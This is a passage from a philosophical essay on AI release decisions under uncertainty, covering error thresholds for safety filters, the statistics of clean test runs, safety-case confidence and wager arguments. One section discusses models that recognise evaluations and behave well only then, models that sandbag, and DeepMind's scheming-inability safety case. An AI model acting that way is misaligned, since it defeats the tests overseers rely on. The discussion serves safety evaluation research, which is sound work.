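Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject Douglas's view, arguing that inductive risk is only the familiar fact that scientists can be wrong, which gives no reason to settle scientific questions with social values. In their view, scientists can resolve disagreements about evidence because they share the aim of finding the truth, whereas disagreements about social values would hinder consensus. They also worry that a scientist who adjusts her standard of evidence to the consequences will drift into wishful thinking. This is a real danger in a company that profits from a lenient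 standard. It is a reason to have some people estimate the failure probability and others set the threshold, but the developer would still need a threshold.

Someone who advises a decision-maker may find the separation hard to maintain. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that they have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. A safety engineer would face a similar problem if her company asked her to label every risk "low", "medium" or "high". If her estimate fell between two labels, she would have to choose one, and she could hardly do so without thinking about what the company would do with her answer.

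### Error costs inside a safety filter

The reasoning that sets the threshold for releasing an AI system can also set the threshold for refusing a request. Many developers block dangerous requests with a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier gives each request a probability of being dangerous, and the developer chooses the probability above which the system refuses. If letting a dangerous request through is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is only nine times as bad, the cutoff should be 10%.

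Developers can also account for how bad each type of error is during training. They train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce its total error on a set of examples, and they have to specify how much each type of error adds to the total. Counting both types equally treats them as equally bad, which would be a strange choice for a filter against biological weapons. Developers can't learn from the training examples how much worse one error is than the other, because that depends on what the filter is for.

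A business that buys access to the system gets these choices without seeing them. Magnus discusses people who form beliefs by relying on software they cannot inspect, and observes that the balance of risks in the software may not reflect their values. It may not even reflect the developer's values, if an engineer on a deadline built something that would ship. Jeffrey's remedy would be to show customers the probability and let them choose the cutoff. That works for a filter against rude language, where the customer suffers most of the harm from a mistake. It would be a bad idea for a filter against biological weapons, because the potential victims are not customers and a customer annoyed by refusals would want a higher cutoff.

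### When higher stakes take away knowledge

Some philosophers think the stakes affect what people know as well as what they should do. On this view, called *pragmatic encroachment*, whether a person's evidence is good enough for knowledge depends partly on how much it matters to them whether the claim is true. Uygun Tunç and Tunç trace the idea to work by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath and by Jason Stanley, and they interpret the argument from inductive risk as this view applied to science.

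In Stanley's best-known examples, a woman sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday afternoon and considers coming back on Saturday to deposit her pay. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If nothing depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. But suppose she has a large bill to pay and not enough money in her account. Banks do sometimes change their hours, and many people would now say that she doesn't know and had better check, even though her evidence is the same.

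The view has some appeal because it sounds odd to say "I know that the bank will be open, but I can't risk coming back tomorrow." If knowledge is what people may rely on when they act, then someone who can't rely on a claim doesn't know it. But it seems strange that she could stop knowing the bank's opening hours because a bill arrived in the post. Opponents can say that she knows in both versions, or in neither, and that the bill only changes whether it is worth checking.

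If pragmatic encroachment is true, a developer and a hospital could read the same test report and only the developer would know that the system is safe. This would be another reason not to pass on the word "safe" without stating the stakes it assumes. But the philosophical dispute should not change anyone's decision about release. The hospital should turn down a system with a 1% chance of failure, whether we say that it doesn't know the system is safe or that it knows but shouldn't rely on that knowledge.

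### What acceptance adds to a calculation

De Finetti's point suggests a stronger claim, that once somebody has the probabilities and the stakes, accepting that a system is safe doesn't help them decide what to do. Suppose a company accepts that a system is safe whenever it is at least 95% confident that the system won't fail, and releases every system it accepts. Suppose also that a release gains 1 if the system works and loses 30 if it fails. A system with a 3% chance of failure passes, but its expected value is +0.07, so the company would have released it anyway by calculating the expected value. A system with a 4% chance of failure also passes, and the company releases it at an expected value of −0.24, when the same calculation would have led it to hold the system back.

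The claim therefore holds as long as the figures are available and the person deciding can use them. Acceptance is still useful in planning a launch, as with the team that has to book a venue. Someone also has to decide when to stop testing and use the current estimate, and that decision is a kind of acceptance.

### Why accepted claims do not add up

Treating claims as settled is especially risky when an argument depends on many of them. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, such as that the filter blocks known attacks, that the monitoring works at night, and that staff respond to alarms within an hour. The developer is 95% confident in each claim and accepts them all. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

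A written safety case may not show that its conclusion is less certain than its premises. If the case consists of ten premises and a conclusion that follows from them, a reader who accepts every premise is committed to the conclusion. But the argument guarantees the conclusion only if all ten premises are true, so a reader who is 95% confident in each premise can be less than 95% confident in the conclusion. Similarly, an author may stand by every sentence in her book but admit in the preface that it must contain some mistakes.

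The claims in a real safety case are unlikely to be independent. If the same overworked team checked all ten, the claims may be wrong together. If a decision-maker knows only that each claim is 95% likely, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50%, if the errors never overlap, to 95%, if any error affects all ten.

A developer would need about 99.7% confidence in each of ten independent claims to be 96.8% confident in all of them, as the example with a loss of 30 requires. This assumes that a single false claim leads to the serious harm, which good safety engineering tries to prevent. If harm can occur only when two independent safeguards fail together, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of harm is 0.25%. A decision-maker therefore needs to know whether one false claim in a safety case is enough to cause the harm, or whether other safeguards would still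 prevent it.

### Separating malfunctions from harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss in a way that makes such layers visible:

expected loss = P(malfunction) × P(harm given malfunction) × average severity of harm.

Srivastava and Sah use "failure" for an error inside the system, whether or not it hurts anyone, so "malfunction" is clearer here. The failure probability in the release example is the probability of serious harm, so it corresponds to the product of the first two factors. Srivastava and Sah let the chance that a malfunction leads to harm depend on how automated the system is, because a person who reviews its decisions can catch some errors before they take effect.

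In their worked example, a lender uses AI to process 1,000 credit applications a month. They assume that 3% of decisions involve a malfunction and that each case of harm costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human oversight, 85% of malfunctions lead to harm, so the expected loss per decision is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275. With human review, only 15% lead to harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. Review therefore saves $1,050,000 a month. If it costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 better off, even though the model makes as many errors as before.

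This gives a developer two ways to get below a threshold. If a system has a 20% chance of a serious malfunction, the developer can meet the 3.2% threshold by improving the model or by making sure that fewer than about 16% of such malfunctions lead to harm. Srivastava and Sah think organisations spend too much on the model and too little on oversight. They chose their figures for illustration and leave testing on real data to future work, so the figures can't establish this claim.

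The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail for general-purpose AI. One is that harm happens only after a malfunction. A model that helps a criminal by doing what he asked may have worked as designed, so the developer would have to count that help as a malfunction or leave misuse out of the calculation. Another assumption is that the level of automation doesn't affect the chance of a malfunction, but a firm that relies heavily on automation may test less carefully. Srivastava and Sah admit that this assumption may have been false in their case study, the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update.

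A more basic problem with their treatment of Knight Capital is that one actual loss can't show what the expected loss was. They assume that the firm could have lost $500 million and that 90% of malfunctions would have led to harm, set the expected loss equal to the $440 million it actually lost, and conclude that the chance of a malfunction was about 98%. But a firm with a 1% chance of a malfunction could have lost the same $440 million when one occurred. The same reasoning would lead a developer to conclude from one harmless release that the risk had been zero.

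### Driverless cars as a favourable case

Driverless cars suit expected-value reasoning unusually well. The main gain and the main loss are both measured in road deaths. Human drivers already kill people, so waiting also does harm, which can be counted. Failures mostly happen one crash at a time, so people can learn from them.

Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year. Engineers think that replacing all of them with driverless cars would cut this to 80, but there is some chance that the cars are worse than they appear and would cause 150. Replacing the drivers would save 20 lives a year if the engineers are right and cause 50 more deaths a year if they are wrong. It therefore saves lives on average as long as the chance that they are wrong is below 20/70, or about 29%. That is a much weaker standard than 3.2%, because the alternative, human driving, also kills people. A regulator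 who compared the 80 deaths with zero instead of 100 would never approve the cars.

Now suppose the chance of error is 40%. Replacing every driver for ten years would save 200 lives if the engineers are right and cause 500 additional deaths if they are wrong, an expected loss of 80 lives. But the region could start by replacing a tenth of its drivers for one year, and then either expand the fleet or withdraw it. If the trial correctly shows which is the case, this plan saves 182 lives over the ten years if the cars are safer than human drivers and causes 5 additional deaths if they are not, an expected gain of about 107 lives. Starting with a trial therefore makes deployment worthwhile in expectation, even though the initial chance of error is still 40%.

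The trial has to be large enough to give that answer. A tenth of the fleet would cause about 8 deaths in the year if the cars are good and 15 if they are bad, and one year's count would usually, but not always, be enough to tell which. With a hundredth of the fleet, the expected numbers are 0.8 and 1.5, too small for one year's count to help much. The region would have to wait longer or also count minor crashes, assuming that cars with fewer minor crashes also have fewer fatal ones. A developer worried that its model might help someone build a biological weapon has a harder problem, because a small trial would almost certainly produce no such attack whether or not the model was dangerous.

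## How far an estimated probability of failure can be trusted

A threshold is useful to a developer only if they have a reasonably good estimate to compare with it. The most direct evidence for a low failure probability is a long series of tests without a failure, and simple statistics can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. When that chance is below 5%, a clean run would have taken unusual luck, so the tester can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for large n,

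p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a billion hours as an example of the reliability that extreme risks require. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for assessing machine-learning components that affect safety, also treats proof by mileage alone as infeasible when failures are rare.

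The bound applies to each trial, but a release decision depends on the chance of serious harm over a whole period. Suppose people will use the system from the earlier release example a million times in that period. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 30, the chance of serious harm over the period must stay below 3.2%, so the chance per use must be less than about 1 in 30 million. Showing that takes about 91 million trials without a failure, or 91 trials for every expected use.

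Aircraft makers meet their targets by combining testing with knowledge of how the software works. Their engineers review the code line by line and check it with automated tools. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software departed from its specification. Software-related crashes came from mistakes about what the software should do, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Nobody understands a large AI model in this way, so its developers have to test it from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence.

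Testers can draw stronger conclusions from a limited number of trials if they use what they already know about a system. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a system has a dangerous defect, and that a defective system would misbehave once in 1,000 trials. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, about 1,650 clean trials lower the chance of a defect from 5% to 1%. *CUBICS* mentions this sort of planning, in which testers choose how many trials to run to reach a set level of confidence. But the result depends on the assumption about how often a defective system misbehaves. If the true rate were once in 100,000 trials, the same 1,650 trials would lower the chance of a defect only from 5% to 4.9%.

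Another way to reduce the number of trials needed is to add a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks what the model does. Testers can bound the failure rate of each at one in 1,000 with about 3,000 trials. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail together is then at most one in a million. Showing this by testing the model alone would take about 3 million trials. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such designs but warn against assuming independence. If the guard also fails on one in ten of the inputs on which the model fails, the bound on the combined rate rises to one in 10,000.

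### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Tests of AI models often meet neither condition. If 3,000 test questions are rewordings of 30 basic ones, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Users also do things that testers never thought of. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) points out that people tend to keep discovering new abilities in advanced models for many months after release. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for weaknesses. If one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 1,000 attackers who each try 1,000 phrasings together have about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and they can then share it.

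A further difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only about 300 of them are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its probability of failure rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 999 tests out of 1,000, only about three informative tests remain. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises. Tests with dramatic stakes are probably easier to recognise than dull ones, so the unrecognised tests may include few of the situations that matter most.

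Models might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability. Häggström argues that this makes safety testing circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. He concludes that such tests are, strictly speaking, useless. This seems too strong, since a model that hides its abilities can still reveal them by mistake, and a failed test is informative even when a pass is not. But his argument does show that a pass deserves less weight as models become better at deception. He notes that, as of August 2025, OpenAI's updated safety framework listed sandbagging among the abilities the company was looking into but not yet testing for.

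Google DeepMind tried to avoid this circularity by testing for the abilities that deception requires. In its safety case on scheming, the company argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). According to Barrett and colleagues, who reused the safety case in their robotics trial, the reviewers found the tests to be only weak evidence that the model lacked these abilities in real deployments.

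The reviewers also asked how long such a result stays valid. Google DeepMind sets a warning level for each dangerous level of ability. If one model stays below the warning level, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled tests will reach the dangerous level. But situational awareness makes a model more useful, so the developer is working to increase an ability that the safety case requires the model to lack.

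### When the argument for an estimate may be wrong

Developers who can't test for a rare disaster have to estimate its probability by argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The decision-maker needs P(X), the probability of the disaster all things considered:

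P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose the reported risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which makes the overall risk about 10,000 times the reported figure. A more precise calculation that lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion would leave the overall risk almost unchanged.

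A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States involved about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The earth's survival had been counted as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction.

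These rates can't be used directly as P(not A), because many errors leave a paper's conclusion intact. The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is untrustworthy than for replacing it.

Allowing for error does not always raise a risk estimate. A mistake may also have made the estimate too high, but an estimate of one in a billion has little room to fall. New arguments offered in support of an estimate may be flawed too, but Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments still help, because all of them would have to fail together. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported risks at face value. A reader who would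 otherwise have revised one in a billion to one in a million should still revise it to about one in 10 million.

At the larger probabilities common in AI, the correction can still change a decision. Suppose tests put a system's failure probability at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the tests were unrepresentative, in which case the failure probability is 30%. The overall probability of failure is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. With the stakes of the earlier example, the expected value of release falls from +0.69 to about −0.21.

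Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws separately in an argument's general theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. In a safety case for AI, flaws in the calculations may be the smallest concern. Google DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers objected that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Better tests of stealth won't repair the argument if the premise is false.

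### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists in the Manhattan Project considered whether the heat might start a nuclear chain reaction in the air and end life on earth. Three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react very readily.

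Their report nevertheless ends with a caveat that Häggström does not find reassuring. It says that the argument is complex and lacks enough experimental support, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In Häggström's account, the test went ahead despite this doubt. But the report dates from 1946, after the test, so its wording can't establish how confident the physicists were on the day.

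If the argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, so almost all of the risk came from the chance that the argument was flawed. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw and a 0.1% chance of ignition given a flaw, the risk was one in a million. If both chances were 1%, it was one in 10,000. Both pairs of figures are guesses, and nothing in the physicists' caveat shows which pair is closer to the truth.

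Assuming the worst protects against wrong values in a model, but not against a process that the model leaves out. In 1954, bomb designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had issued the ignition report, predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield the equivalent of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium in the bomb. Ord and colleagues use this example to show that experts in a hard science can get a model badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high.

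The ignition argument had some protection against such an error, because the physicists argued separately that a large enough fireball would also lose energy through the scattering of light by fast electrons. They also acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. In such a case, the formula supports better measurements of how nitrogen reacts, ideally with a second team working on the problem by a different method. This is close to what the physicists themselves asked for.

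Häggström sees a parallel in the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it. The physicists had better grounds for their judgement, because they had a well-tested theory of energy loss, whereas OpenAI was generalising from trials of a system that nobody fully understood. But a mistake about GPT-4 would not necessarily have led to disaster, while a fire in the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

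### When the estimate is a range

After allowing for untested uses and flawed arguments, an engineer may be unable to justify a single failure probability and might say only that it lies between 0.1% and 10%. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*. If success gains 1 and failure loses 30, the expected value of release ranges from about +0.97 to −2.1, so she needs another rule to decide whether to release.

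| Rule | Failure probability it amounts to | Value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10% | −2.1 | Withhold |
| Ordinary average of the two ends | 5.05% | −0.57 | Withhold |
| Average by ratio (geometric mean) | 1% | +0.69 | Release |
| Weighted mix, a quarter of the weight on the worst case | About 2.6% | +0.20 | Release |

Under the worst-case rule, the highest estimate alone determines the decision. If 99 experts estimate a 0.1% probability of failure and one estimates 10%, the developer withholds the system, as it would if all 100 had estimated 10%. The rule is easiest to defend when the losses from failure are irreversible and withholding the system would do little harm.

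Averaging uses both ends of the range, but the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%. The geometric mean is 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one. Both are reasonable midpoints, but they lead to opposite decisions. An average also doesn't show how uncertain the engineer was, because a range from 5% to 5.1% would also have an ordinary average of about 5%.

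A weighted mix lets the developer choose how cautious to be. Here, release is the better option if the worst case gets less than about 32% of the weight. The evidence doesn't determine that weight, so a developer who has already seen the range can choose 30% and launch. Setting the weight before anyone makes the estimate would at least prevent this.

All the rules give the same answer if the whole range lies on one side of the 3.2% threshold. When the range includes the threshold, as it does here, narrowing the range may be more useful than arguing about which rule to use.

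### Whether to wait for another test

One can calculate the value of a test before running it. For the earlier system with a 5% failure probability, suppose a new test would catch 80% of the systems that will fail and wrongly flag 10% of those that will not.

| What the system would do | Passes the test | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| Fail | 1% | 4% |

The probability of a pass is 86.5%, of which 1 percentage point comes from systems that would fail. A pass lowers the failure probability to 1/86.5, or about 1.2%, which makes release worthwhile. A warning raises it to about 30%, so the developer should withhold the system. Releasing only after a pass has an expected value of 0.855 × 1 − 0.01 × 30, or about 0.56. Without the test, the best choice was to withhold the system, for a value of 0, so the test is worth about 0.56, compared with 0.95 for a perfect test.

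Waiting for a test is not worthwhile if the losses from delay exceed the value of the test, or if no result could change the decision. With these stakes and error rates, a developer who starts from a failure probability below about 0.4% should release the system even after a warning, because the warning would still leave the probability below the 3.2% threshold. If the starting probability is above about 13%, even a pass would not justify release. The test is worth running only between those two figures, and it is most valuable when the starting probability is near the threshold.

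An urgent opportunity does not necessarily justify skipping the test. In the earlier example, immediate release was worth −0.55, slightly better than withholding the system and losing an opportunity worth 0.6. If the opportunity disappears during the test, the developer loses 0.6 but gains about 0.56 from the test, for a total of roughly −0.04. This is still about half a unit better than releasing immediately.

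All of this assumes that the developer knows what share of failures the test catches. If the model often recognises the test, and the test therefore catches only 20% of failures instead of 80%, a pass lowers the failure probability only to about 4.5%. Releasing after a pass then has an expected value of about −0.35. The test has to catch at least 43% of failures for a pass to justify release. Running the test again doesn't help if the second run misses the same failures.

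### Stating confidence in a safety case

Developers who write safety cases also have to say how confident readers should be in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. This part claims that if people used a model for a new type of attack, the developer would notice and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depends on three steps (detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down) and four supporting assumptions. For 95% confidence in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of these seven parts.

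To show how the method works, Barrett and colleagues chose confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three steps, and four more for the assumptions. Multiplying all seven gave 20% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, which gave zero confidence. Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume that the parts are independent, but the cautious one doesn't need this assumption, because it already allows for the worst case, in which the doubts never overlap.

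Both methods penalise thoroughness, because each extra assumption an author writes down lowers the calculated confidence. The framework that Barrett and colleagues used lets assessors adjust the result by hand, but this brings back the subjectivity that the numbers were meant to limit. A better remedy is to support the same claim with separate lines of evidence, so that it can still hold if one of them fails.

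The inputs are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts and combining their estimates. This makes the figures easier to reproduce, but models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. Some of the uncertainty is even harder to quantify. Developers propose monitoring because they can't foresee new kinds of attack, but they then have to estimate how likely the monitoring is to miss them. Barrett and colleagues found that attempting these estimates can improve a safety case even when the resulting numbers aren't credible.

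The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had a similar experience when they graded its evidence. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The two people who did this found it a useful discipline, but the grades themselves were "not directly useful". In the robotics trial, the team produced no confidence assessment because it considered its safety case too immature.

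Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to state both how safe the system is and how confident readers can be in that assessment. A developer might say, for example, that it is 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than 1%. This leaves out how high the failure probability could be if the 1% limit is wrong, which has a 5% chance. If it would then be 30%, the overall probability of failure is at most about 2.5%, and release is worthwhile with the stakes used here. If it would be 60%, the overall probability could be as high as 4%, and the developer should hold the system back. Bloomfield and Rushby mention methods for estimating how wrong an assessment might be, and a customer deciding whether to rely on the system would need that estimate too.

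## Wager arguments for accepting a claim without enough evidence

Developers who can't tell whether a system's failure probability is above or below the threshold still have to decide what to do with the system. Some people rely on wager arguments in such cases. A *wager argument* is an argument for accepting a claim, or acting on it, based only on what could be gained or lost, without showing that the claim is true. The best-known example is in notes by the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, published in 1670 after his death. He argued that people should live as believers even though they can't determine by reason whether God exists.

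### Pascal's three arguments

In 1972, the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished three arguments in Pascal's notes: one from dominance, one from expected value at even odds, and one from an infinite prize.

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in at least one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a gambler who knows nothing about a coin. She wins $1 for a correct call, and the other player pays her an extra $1 for choosing heads. Heads then pays $2 or $1 and tails pays $0 or $1, so she should choose heads without giving the coin any probability at all. Pascal's argument from dominance has three premises:

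1. If God exists, wagering for God gains everything and wagering against God brings misery.
2. If God does not exist, both choices lead to the same result.
3. A rational person chooses the dominant option.

Pascal imagines an opponent who disputes the second premise by replying "I may perhaps wager too much." If God does not exist, believers have given up time and pleasures for nothing. If that counts as a loss, wagering for God no longer dominates.

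The argument from expected value accounts for what the bettor could lose. Pascal supposes that God is as likely to exist as not and that the wager stakes one life. At even odds, a prize of two lives would make the bet fair, and a prize of three would make it favourable, with an expected return of 1.5 lives for the one staked. Pascal concludes that people should wager for God because salvation is worth far more than three lives. Hacking called the even odds "a monstrous premiss". Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, as with a lottery ticket that either wins or loses.

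By "Pascal's wager", most people mean the argument from an infinite prize. Its premises are that salvation has infinite value while everything else at stake is finite, that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability p, which need not be 1/2, and that rationality requires choosing the option with the highest expected value. In the table, f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values.

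| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | Finite |

Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists supports the wager as strongly as an even chance.

Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a very large finite prize can work as well as an infinite one. The wager only has to persuade actual people, and since there are finitely many, one of them has the smallest positive credence in God. If that credence is one in a trillion and a person gives up at most one unit of utility by wagering, a prize of a trillion units is enough. This version fits standard decision theory, which does not allow infinite values, but it still lets a tiny chance of a huge prize outweigh everything else, a consequence philosophers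 call *fanaticism*.

### Rival gods and coin tosses

Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could argue in the same way as Pascal. If some other god rewards those who reject Pascal's church, rejecting it also has infinite expected value, and the wager ends in a tie. Defenders have proposed breaking the tie by choosing the most probable of the infinite prizes. They would give little or no weight to gods with no tradition behind them. James Cargile, for example, imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number best. This reply may deal with invented gods, but Pascal's readers also knew about Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism. To rank those by probability, they would need the sort of evidence the wager was supposed to make unnecessary.

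Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, argues that Pascal's conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinite, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. So does wagering only if a lottery ticket wins, or even having a beer and forgetting the matter, because anyone who does so still has some chance of ending up a believer. Every act then has infinite expected value, so the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

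Bradley Monton, in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011), defends Pascal against this objection. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God, and gets tails, has the same reason to toss again, and heads will almost certainly come up eventually. But a person could avoid this by making each attempt less likely to succeed than the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, wagering for God if a given number comes up, has only a 50% chance of ever doing so.

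A simpler repair is to say that a 90% chance of an infinite good is better than a 10% chance of it. That seems obviously right, but it requires an infinity that shrinks when multiplied by a fraction. In number systems with this property, adding one unit to an infinite value also makes it larger, whereas Pascal held that nothing could be better than salvation. Hájek thinks defenders have to give up either the argument's validity or Pascal's theology. Someone who uses the argument for a secular purpose can give up the theology, but still has to answer the objection about rival gods.

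### Accepting what one cannot believe

Pascal also imagined a listener who is persuaded by the argument but says, "I am so made that I cannot believe." He advised the listener to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed. Hájek and Jackson distinguish a wager on believing in God from a wager on acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. People can choose how to act, so the inability to believe at will is no objection to the second kind of wager. For this reason, Shaffer treats the wager as a choice about acceptance.

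Acceptance alone may not earn the reward, though. In Shaffer's version of the table, a person who acts like a believer without ever becoming one still faces damnation. He treats the infinite gains and losses as cancelling out, so that only the finite pleasures of an unreligious life affect the result, and concludes that people should *not* accept that God exists unless acceptance reliably leads to belief. The infinities don't cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. But Shaffer is right that it matters whether the reward is for acceptance or for belief. A hospital gains as much from a useful AI system whether or not its developer believes the system is safe, so in this respect a wager on acceptance suits a release decision better than it suits religion.

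### James's conditions for a choice beyond the evidence

The American philosopher William James defended a limited right to go beyond the evidence in *The Will to Believe* (1896), partly in answer to Clifford's essay about the shipowner. He allowed people to follow their hopes and inclinations when evidence cannot settle a question and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is *live* if each option is a real possibility for the person choosing. James noted that Pascal's masses and holy water would not tempt anyone without a prior leaning towards them. A choice is *forced* if the person cannot avoid it. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. A choice is *momentous* if it is a rare or irreversible opportunity with high stakes, such as an invitation to join a polar expedition.

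Whether to release an AI system is usually a live question for its developer and often a momentous one, but much less often a forced one. The developer must either release the system today or not, but not releasing it today includes testing it for another month, letting fifty vetted customers use it, or releasing it without its most dangerous features. James considered the religious choice forced because someone who waits for proof misses the benefits of faith as surely as someone who rejects it. By that standard, a release decision is forced only if waiting would lose the benefits as surely as cancelling the system. In the earlier example, where a good test was worth about 0.56 units, the developer could lose half a unit by waiting for the result and still do better than by cancelling.

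Some deployment decisions are nearly forced because waiting for evidence would lose most of the benefit. An example is a system that could help doctors choose treatments in an epidemic that will peak in two weeks, before any useful test could finish. Even then, the developer could start with a few hospitals where doctors check every recommendation. A rival's launch date is a weaker reason to treat the choice as forced, because the company may lose customers by waiting but the public loses very little.

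Irreversibility makes a choice momentous, but in a release decision it is often a reason to wait. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can still publish them later, but it can't get them back once other people have copied them.

James also limited his permission to questions that evidence can't settle. He thought that scientific questions rarely force a choice and that scientists should normally wait for the evidence. Many safety questions are scientific questions of this kind. He allowed that believing something can sometimes help make it true, as when someone wins a friend by trusting that the other person likes them. But a developer's faith in a model doesn't make the model safer, and may well lead the developer to monitor it less carefully.

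### Wagers with nothing to lose

Some philosophers have used wagers to defend assumptions that people can't do without. One is that patterns in past observations will continue. The evidence for this assumption is itself past observations, so arguing from that evidence is circular. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, accepted in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that nobody can show that induction will succeed. He compared relying on induction to operating on a gravely ill patient when the doctor doesn't know whether the operation will help but knows that nothing else could. The operation is justified even if nobody believes it will work.

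Suppose an investigator wants to know how often some event happens in the long run. She can assume that the rate so far will continue, and revise the figure as new results come in. If there is a stable long-run rate, her estimates will eventually get as close to it as she likes and stay there. If there isn't one, no method could find it. She therefore has nothing to lose by using induction.

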